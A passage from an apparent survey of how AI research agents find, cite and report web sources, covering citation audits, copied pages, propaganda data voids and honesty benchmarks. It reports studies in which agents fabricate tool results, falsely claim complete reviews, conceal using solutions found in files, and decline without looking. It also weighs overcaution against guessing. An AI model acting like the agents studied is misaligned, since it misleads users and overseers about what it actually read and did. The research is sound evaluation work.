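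This test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 was told to add invented details, the test caught 74%. It did worst on articles that journalists had written from the same agency story or press release, catching only 17%, because journalists usually add details of their own.

Removing the detected copies made phi4 accept far fewer false claims. The researchers inserted invented claims into real articles and gave phi4 either every report of a claim or only one from each group of detected copies. When the copies were rewritten by AI, removing them cut the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51% to 49%. The method did not help when two outlets had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

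Each of these tests covers part of the job. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no benchmark yet follows a claim from the answer through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

### Should agents rank human-written text higher?

One view is that search tools should favour human-written text. A person can attend a meeting or try out a repair, while a model without such access can only rework what others have recorded. Pages by the same model may also share its mistakes, so ten of them add less information than ten pages by different people. Agents that cite rewrites as readily as originals also weaken the reward for original work. Yu, Kim and Kim take a similar position. They want rankings to weigh provenance along with relevance and accuracy, and suggest flagging fluent pages that cite few sources before adding them to a search index.

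The opposing view is that a text should be judged only on its accuracy and accountability, whoever or whatever wrote it. The best evidence for this comes from Yu, Kim and Kim's own experiment, in which AI-written summaries were correct more often than the original pages. A penalty for AI authorship would have counted against those summaries. It would also count against a council notice that an official drafted with a chatbot and then checked, even though the council answers for every word. Where detectors raise many false alarms, as on bilingual pages, it would penalize people who had used no AI.

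Texts written by people aren't always independent of each other either. The articles in which Metales and colleagues found so much copying all predate ChatGPT, and so does the error about the Casio watch.

But an accurate page may add nothing new, which is probably why those summaries hardly improved the answers. A ranking based only on accuracy could fill the top ten results with copies of one report, and the agent would have no way to notice if that report was wrong.

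I think what a page adds is a better test than whether a person wrote it. An agent should prefer pages with first-hand evidence and a publisher who will correct mistakes, and should count a page and its rewrites as one source. Human authorship is at best a rough stand-in for those qualities when an agent can't check them directly. In the Aldermere case, the newspaper's report ranks ahead of the five pages about budget cuts because its reporter attended the meeting and read the engineer's survey. It would still rank ahead of them if the reporter had used a chatbot to tidy up the prose.

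## How often are sourced answers wrong? Audits of products in use

A citation can fail in four ways, and a headline figure for "wrong" AI answers often combines several of them. The table gives an example of each, all about the Aldermere swimming pool.

| Failure | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page does not exist | The answer links to an article the newspaper never published | Anyone who clicks the link |
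| The page exists but does not support the sentence | The answer cites the newspaper's report for a reopening date that the report does not mention | Anyone who reads the page |
| The page supports the sentence but is wrong | The answer cites a page that blames budget cuts | Someone with better evidence |
| The page is a copy of the original | The answer credits a regional site that reprinted the newspaper's report | Someone who looks for the original |

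Audits are best at measuring the failures that have least to do with changes in the web. Inventing a web address or misreading a page is the agent's own mistake, but an agent may cite a false page or a copy because nobody wrote a better page or because its publisher closed it to agents. Software can easily check links, but it can't identify a false page without the right answer to compare it with.

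### Addresses that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten search tools and research agents cited. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages. They counted the address as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if not.

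By this measure, between 3% and 13% of each product's addresses were fabricated, and between 5% and 18% failed because they were either fabricated or dead. For OpenAI's deep research product, 10.1% failed and 3.5% were fabricated, so about two-thirds of the failed addresses had once led to real pages. For Google's, 18.5% failed and 13.3% were fabricated. Four of OpenAI's other models had fabricated addresses but no dead ones, which suggests that they wrote some addresses without having retrieved the page.

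Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate web addresses more often than simpler search tools do (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and 73% of the addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent fabricated addresses less often than the average search tool.

They also describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, although the rates could be too high. If a real page goes offline and the Internet Archive never saved it, their method counts it as fabricated. This error will become more common as more local newspapers block the Archive. The count of dead links may also overstate the agents' errors, because the researchers tested answers collected earlier, and some links may have worked then.

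Agents can remove most bad addresses by checking them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out addresses the tool could not classify, often because of a paywall or a block on bots. Such unclassified addresses made up 20.2% of Claude's final citations. The researchers opened a sample of them from all three models in a real browser and found that 11% were neither live nor blocked. At that rate, about 3% of Claude's final addresses were still bad.

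### Working links that do not support the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) also checked the content of the cited pages. They built research agents from 14 models and gave them questions from a set of 130. Software matched each sentence in the agents' reports to a citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and supported the facts in the sentence.

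For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of linked pages were on topic. But the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the sentence is right.

The support figures are probably too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence in that passage that had no citation of its own, so an agent's introductory remark could count as a claim that the page failed to support. This also affects comparisons between models, since it would lower the figure more for a model that cites once per paragraph than for one that cites every sentence. The judge further lowered the figures by counting uncertain citations as failures.

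Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the agents could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute the fall to information overload. Longer reports might also contain more uncited sentences, which the software would count against the agent. Either way, the fall was not caused by the web getting worse between the short searches and the long ones.

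This test also can't detect a false source. An agent that accurately repeated the page blaming budget cuts would pass.

### News excerpts and blocked publishers

The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results.

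More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. The test measured how well the tools found and credited articles, so it does not show that they would answer 60% of questions about the news incorrectly. Each tool received each excerpt only once.

Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Perplexity Pro cited reprints for three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News reprint of an article from USA Today, which blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The block may have directly caused this last error, because the reprint may have been the only version ChatGPT could open.

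The researchers expected each tool to identify articles from publishers that allowed its crawler and to decline to identify the rest. But Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that barred it. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled articles in National Geographic, which also barred Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity may have ignored the publishers' rules, but it could also have found the text in reprints, quotations or another company's search index.

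The tools also failed often when robots.txt did not block them. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and the newspaper's owner had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts. Some publishers may have used network blocks that the researchers couldn't see. Still, a Google search could find every article, so closed sites are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

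### News questions in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. They did not know which assistant had written each one, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

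Of the answers audited, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of 34% for the other three products.

The 31% sourcing figure combines claims that the cited page does not support with answers that give no source. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links and wrongly credited reprints as separate errors, but the figure does not show how common each was. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. That instruction may have raised the figure, since an assistant asked for BBC sources might credit the BBC with something it found elsewhere.

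Some of the wrong answers were clearly caused by the model. When asked in May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and then gave the date of his death. In other cases the problem was the source. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The link worked and the article supported the claim, but the news was almost 20 years old. The report gives examples of both kinds of error but doesn't count them. An old stored copy of a page could cause the same kind of error as an old article, and a grader who saw only the answer could not tell which was the cause.

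### Have error rates fallen?

The BBC had run a smaller version of this audit in December 2024. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% then to 37% by mid-2025. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could easily be due to chance. The BBC had also switched from paid or business versions of three of the four assistants to free ones, so the comparison understates the improvement if the paid versions were better.

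Neither the Tow Center nor the EBU appears to have published a repeat of its audit in 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, still gave the 2025 figures.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a separate series of audits in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive civic subjects. But the chatbots presented outdated facts as current and sometimes applied one UK nation's rules to all four. These problems resemble those the broadcasters found, but the questions and grading differ too much to show a trend.

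Onweller and colleagues tested successive models by the same method, which makes their results easier to compare. The share of citations that were supported rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. Newer models were therefore not reliably better at this task in early 2026, though differences in how they place citations could account for some of the changes.

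### Asking the same question twice

An audit that finds different error rates between one year and another also has to allow for variation between two runs on the same day. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* for three Google products: ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. They collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared the sources for the 7,439 where all three products gave at least one.

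The measure of overlap was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in both lists. Two lists of ten that share three sources contain 17 different sources, so their similarity is 3/17, or 0.18. Search and AI Overviews averaged 0.18, Search and Gemini 0.16, and AI Overviews and Gemini 0.11. The last figure is equivalent to about two shared sources in lists of ten.

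Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of Google's AI products, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

They also ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time. The table's last column converts the average similarity into a rough number of shared sources, assuming each list has ten sources.

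| Product | Similarity between two runs | Shared sources out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 0.78 | About 9 |
| AI Overviews | 0.66 | About 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | About 6 |

Trivial changes in wording also changed the sources. The researchers edited 200 queries by, for example, adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's". By the measure that gives more weight to top results, the overlap in AI Overviews' sources fell from 0.69 between identical queries to 0.49 between the original and edited versions. When a query's sources changed more, its answers also tended to differ more.

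Getting different sources when repeating a question to Gemini does not show whether the web has changed, because about four in ten sources would differ anyway. An auditor has to ask each question several times on both dates and check that the sources differ more between dates than between runs on the same date. Full Fact's daily questions make this check possible, but the Tow Center's single run does not. Different sources may still give the same facts, and Grossman and colleagues measured how far the source lists overlap without grading the answers for accuracy.

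### The Pravda network and data voids

The best-known claim that bad pages are corrupting chatbots' answers concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin falsehoods. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear response in 18.2%. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods in bulk so that models would learn them in training or find them through search.

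Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four (1%) used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

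The 33.5% and 5% figures could both be right, because NewsGuard tested more chatbots and chose different claims. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or grading rules, used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the last objection depends on how it decided which answers belonged there.

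Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids are the cause. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of prompts, but the sites appeared only when the prompt was narrow. The rates in the table are based on 32 answers per prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers referring to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matching a Pravda story | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
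| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

This is fair evidence that chatbots turn to Pravda sites when little else is available. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a propagandist who wanted to reach chatbots would do best to cover topics that nobody else does. Lawfare, a website on national security and law, describes both propaganda that exploits data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues also accept that someone can create a void on purpose. A page published to groom chatbots can therefore also rank highly because of a data void.

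The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came from Copilot, and they would make up almost a third of its 104 answers. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so visible Pravda citations cannot explain most of the errors. Gemini may have relied on stored knowledge or other pages, or accepted what the prompt implied.

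These data voids more likely exist because no reputable outlet had written about such obscure claims than because reputable publishers had shut out AI crawlers. Copilot, which cited the Pravda network most, was probably among the chatbots with the best access to reputable news. It uses the same crawler as the Bing search engine, and none of the 20 publishers in the Tow Center's test had blocked that crawler. However, Alyukov and colleagues did not check whether there were relevant pages that Copilot could not open.

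In a further test in 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The result is encouraging, but it cannot be compared directly with the 33.5% of 2025 because the questions were new and fewer chatbots were tested. A chatbot can also correct a question in its first sentence, whereas a search engine mostly lists pages.

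### Is the web or the model to blame?

None of these audits can measure how many errors come from changes in the web, because each records only what products did with the web as it was, with no comparison to the same web with its missing pages restored. Rao and colleagues come closest by separating dead links from fabricated ones, but a dead link can also be caused partly by the model, if it reproduced an old address from its training data.

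A proper comparison would keep the model and questions the same and change only the pages. Researchers would first save all the pages the agent might need, including those from closed sites, with their publishers' permission. They would then run every question several times under each of these conditions.

| Pages the agent can read | What the error rate measures |
|---|---|
| All saved pages | Errors that remain with full access |
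| All except those from sites that bar the agent | The effect of closing |
| All except an equal number chosen at random | The effect of having fewer pages |
| All saved pages again, at the end | Whether restoring access undoes the damage |

Suppose the agent gets 10% of answers wrong with full access, 16% without the closed sites and 12% without the randomly chosen pages. Closing would then add six percentage points to the error rate, two from having less to read and four from losing those particular publishers. With 500 questions, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about four points only one time in twenty, so the six-point increase would probably be real. Graders would also have to count "I found no account of the cause" separately from wrong answers, or an agent would score worse for being careful.

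No published audit of a commercial product seems to have changed the available pages while keeping the model and questions the same. Laboratory studies have done part of this by adding pages. Accuracy barely changed when Yu, Kim and Kim added AI-written summaries, but it fell sharply when *DRNOISE* added misleading pages. These experiments show that the method works and that the effect depends on which pages are added, but not what happens when a reputable site closes.

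Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although each appeared in both Google Search and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a control that sites can use to stay out of Gemini's answers. Gemini therefore lacked sources that two other Google products could use for the same questions.

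On questions about American politicians, 15.0% of Gemini's rated sources had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 10.6% for Google Search. This is consistent with publishers' blocking making Gemini's sources worse, but only about half of the sources had a rating, and the three products also choose sources differently for other reasons. For example, AI Overviews cited sites that bar Google-Extended less often than Google Search did, even though it could still read them. A less credible source may also be correct on a simple fact, such as when a senator was elected. To measure how blocking affects accuracy, the researchers would need to grade Gemini's answers with and without access to those 21 publishers.

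The same design could test the effect of AI-written text by removing AI-written pages from the saved copy. Allaham and Diakopoulos classified about 16% of cited sources as AI-written, but nobody has yet rerun their questions without those pages to see whether the answers improve.

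## What an honest agent says about its sources

An answer is accurate if what it says about the world is true, and honest about its sources if it gives a true account of what the agent read and found. An auditor can judge this honesty by comparing the answer with the log of the agent's searches and fetches, without knowing whether a language model can intend to deceive.

An answer can be accurate without being honest. Suppose an agent sees only the headline "Why the pool closed" in its search results because the Aldermere newspaper's server blocks it from opening the report. It guesses from stored knowledge that corrosion was the cause and cites the report. The guess is right, but the citation misleads the user because the agent never read the report. Another agent writes that budget cuts were probably the cause, and adds that its only source was one unsigned page and that it could not open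 the newspaper's report. This answer is wrong, but it is honest about its sources, so the user knows what to check.

An ordinary citation check would pass the lucky guess, because the report does support the sentence. Only the log reveals the problem.

### What a citation implies

Most readers will take a citation to mean that the agent opened a current copy of the page, read the relevant part and found support for the claim. Phrases such as "no evidence was found" and "most sources agree" imply that the agent searched widely. Each of these implications can be false when sources are closed to the agent, have disappeared or copy one another.

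| What the answer implies | How it can be false | A true alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the page | The page is closed or gone, and the agent saw only a search snippet | "A search extract says..." |
| It read the relevant part | A paywall hid everything after the abstract | "The abstract reports..." |
| It read a current copy | The service used a copy stored before a correction | "As of 2 June..." |
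| It found support there | The detail comes from a rewrite, but the answer cites the closed original | Cite the rewrite |
| "No evidence was found" | The evidence is on sites that refuse the agent | "I found none on the pages I could open" |
| "Most sources agree" | Most of the pages copy one report | "Several pages repeat one report" |

When several agents divide the work, the writing agent can easily cite a page it never saw. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system whose writer receives a plan, one-page research notes and a numbered list of addresses that other agents have verified. According to the instructions for the paper's human annotators, a sentence may be based on the titles in that list.

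Agents cite sources more accurately when they read more of each page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model and found that the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw more of each source. The share was also 58% for sources known to be the right ones, so finding the right page did not make up for reading too little of it.

### What a fruitless search shows

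How much "no evidence was found" tells a reader depends on how likely the search was to find the evidence if it existed. Suppose a user asks whether anyone has studied a particular treatment. Let p be the probability that a study exists, judged before the search, and c the chance that the search would catch it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a study exists is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

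If a study was as likely to exist as not, and a search that would catch 90% of such studies finds nothing, there is still a 9% chance that one exists (0.05 / 0.55). If the search would catch only half of them, the chance is 33% (0.25 / 0.75). If a study was 80% likely to exist beforehand, perhaps because regulators require one, those chances rise to 29% and 67%.

Closed sites lower c, the chance that a search finds a study that exists, without changing anything the user can see. Suppose a search finds 90% of the studies on open pages but none on closed ones, and 40% of studies are on closed pages. It then finds 54% overall. If a study was as likely as not to exist before the search, finding nothing leaves a 32% chance that it exists, compared with 9% if all the pages were open. Running more searches wouldn't help much, because they would all miss the closed pages. An agent rarely knows c,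 but it can report what c depends on, such as which databases it searched and which sites blocked it.

Copied pages can also make a search narrower than it seems. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave search agents questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They then added eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection and left the passage with the right answer in place. The agents switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

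The copies did much of this damage by leading agents to stop searching early. One agent's average fell from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9. The three agents studied most closely reached the original passage in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy and in 20% to 31% with eight. With eight copies, they followed the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they had retrieved the original and in 70% to 85% when they had not. An agent that stopped after reading the copies could truthfully report that every page it read agreed, but a reader would assume it had looked further.

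These were small models, and the result may not hold for the largest ones. With a model of any size, an agent that reports agreement among its sources should also say whether it looked for the original source.

### Do models decline when the text is not enough?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models decline to answer when the retrieved text does not settle the question. They called a text sufficient if it contained enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even an incorrect one. So a page that blames budget cuts for the Aldermere closure is sufficient, but the council's "closed for maintenance" is not. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition to questions from three collections, after its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

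Models were less likely to decline to answer when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. When it did not, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially on questions that required combining several facts.

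However, the models also answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. For others, the model filled a gap in the text from stored knowledge. Declining all such questions would lose many correct answers, but citing only the retrieved page would misstate where the answer came from. An honest agent would say which part of its answer the page supports and which part it is supplying itself.

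Agents may be reluctant to decline partly because of how developers train them. A common method gives a model one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so a wrong guess scores the same as declining. Yang and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 this way. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of the questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%.

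Subtracting λ points for each wrong answer changes the incentive. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average and declining scores zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of four points sets it at 80%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test in which the model answers factual questions without searching and loses a point for each incorrect answer. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. The penalty changes what a developer rewards, but it does not guarantee that a model can judge its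 own chance of being right.

Whether a model declines also depends on things other than the evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested for this declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the key passage was missing than when it was available. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) held the type of evidence constant and varied the conversation before it. When an earlier assistant message had confidently stated an answer, Google's Gemma declined 31.9 points less often on neutral evidence. When a user insisted on a claim, OpenAI's gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often. That user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these replies may mean only that the model could not confirm it.

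Fact-checking systems also struggle with conflicting evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or contradictory evidence.

### Do agents report failures and unread material?

An agent may also have to report that it could not get the text at all. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced models to call a tool that always returned unusable output. For a question about an account balance, the tool returned "#Zx!!". The researchers sorted the models' replies into four kinds.

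- An honest report said that the tool had returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal gave a false reason, such as not being able to look up balances.
- A hedged answer gave a value with a warning.
- A fabrication gave a value without one.

Fabrications and unfaithful refusals counted as dishonest. With instructions typical of a commercial product, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but returned an unusable value, the rate averaged about 19%, ranging from 3.5% for results cut off before the value to 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]". Hedging occurred in only one of 5,111 responses.

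A web server's outright refusal of a request resembles a reported error, but some servers return a success code with only a paywall notice, which resembles a hidden failure. Zhang's survey of empty responses showed that this happens often enough to matter.

Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87% by instructing the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Adding the instruction to the prompts of three widely used agent frameworks also helped, but between 3.6% and 6.1% of replies were still dishonest. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so these rates do not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

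*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. In 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model, the agent confidently gave a specific wrong answer. When the tool denied permission, the agent honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. But one agent received only half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total for all rows. The true total was 48,750.

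This example suggests why cutting off text did little harm in Sethi and colleagues' test, where the cut removed the value the model needed and left an obvious gap. But a model can still add up half a table, or find a conclusion of sorts in the first half of an article. Cut text is probably more dangerous when it ends in a plausible place than in the middle of a word.

A clear error message doesn't guarantee an honest report either. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark that gives models a known failure and tests only how they report it, found that some models still claimed success.

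Agents also misreport work that nothing prevented them from doing. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's limit. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one.

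The table shows what the agents said about these incomplete reviews, with totals for all twelve models and separate figures for four of them.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
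| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews disclosed that they were incomplete. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually omitted this disclosure, so a test that counted only false claims would have rated it much too highly. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

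These agents reviewed local files, mostly code, so the rates may differ for web research. But the task resembles reading and summarising twenty search results, and a user who asks for a thorough search is even less likely to notice that the agent skipped some.

Developers now run related tests before releasing a model. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic scores whether a model misrepresents the contents of files and tool outputs, leaves out important facts, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented what it had read significantly less than earlier models and made fewer false claims of completion. Anthropic says such scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often a user would run into these problems.

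The system card also reports that an automated classifier found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training episodes on a shared set of tasks. This figure isn't comparable to the 36% of all runs in which Smyth and colleagues found a false claim of a full review, because Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut cases, the tasks differ, and Smyth and colleagues did not test Mythos 5.1.

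The test in the system card that comes closest to measuring honest citation used coding tasks whose solution was already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and finding a solution in the files isn't necessarily wrong. But a user would probably think the model had worked it out, much as a reader of an uncredited rewrite may think its publisher did the reporting.

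### When the tool does not report the cut

If the fetcher silently drops the second half of a page and the model says it read the page, the product has given the user a false account. The model has a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, because it could not detect the cut and is reporting everything in its record. But the user is relying on the whole product, including the fetcher. The product's maker knows about the limit, or can find out, and can make the tool report it.

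In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found that tools in a working research assistant for a historical archive misreported their searches. When asked for documents from 1920, the search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" although 4,772 matched, because it never fetched more than 20. Another tool printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters, and it missed a word that first appeared 72 characters past that point.

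Jeffries measured the effect by giving Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tool results in two wordings, one that stated the limits and one that left them out.

| What the original wording left out | Answers with unsupported claims, original wording | Answers with unsupported claims, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% |
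| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which of two numbering systems an ID number belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Most of the false claims therefore came from the wording of the tool's output, which a developer can change. Some of the clear versions also told the model how to handle the limit, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the instructions. Clear wording barely helped with ID numbers, perhaps because the output did not contain the number the user had asked for, and the models gave the number it did contain instead.

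Adding a second model to check the answers would not have solved the problem. Checkers given only the tool's original wording accepted false answers about search limits, totals and estimates in all 90 judgements, but they rejected the same answers in all 90 when given the clear wording.

The same remedy applies to web pages. A fetcher could report how much of a page it kept, along with the fetch times and error codes that Chen and colleagues found in some services. But better reporting by tools won't be enough. The file reviewers in Smyth and colleagues' test had a complete record of what they had opened, yet most of those that missed files still misled the user.

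### The cost of too much caution

An agent that often declines to answer or attaches warnings to everything could avoid most false claims, but it would be less useful. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about satellite images and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. The table covers 41 questions that required the model to recognise something on a map. The last two columns combine how often each model answered with how often its answers were right.

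| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Right, of all runs | Wrong, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but its share of right answers was 31 points lower than GPT-6 Sol's, while its share of wrong answers was only 19.5 points lower. Its caution is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of a question about a drug dose, but probably not of one about a restaurant.

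An agent can also be dishonest when it declines to answer. On the benchmark's wider set of recognition questions, GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models often chose "insufficient evidence" after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. A user would take that to mean the agent had looked and found too little. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in tasks where agents could have retrieved the evidence they needed to proceed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly stopped in 30.8% of cases.

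Warnings lose their value when they appear in almost every answer. If an agent writes "sources may be incomplete" in 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, seeing the warning raises the odds of an error by only about 6%. If the warning appears in 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, seeing it multiplies those odds by six. A useful warning names a specific gap that could change what the reader does. Other details, such as the full list of pages opened, can go in a log the reader can open.

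An agent can often make a narrower claim instead of adding a warning. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The paper suggests reporting only that the test with the simulated client had finished in 19 milliseconds. Similarly, writing "the abstract reports" instead of "the study shows" takes no more words and tells the reader how much the agent read.

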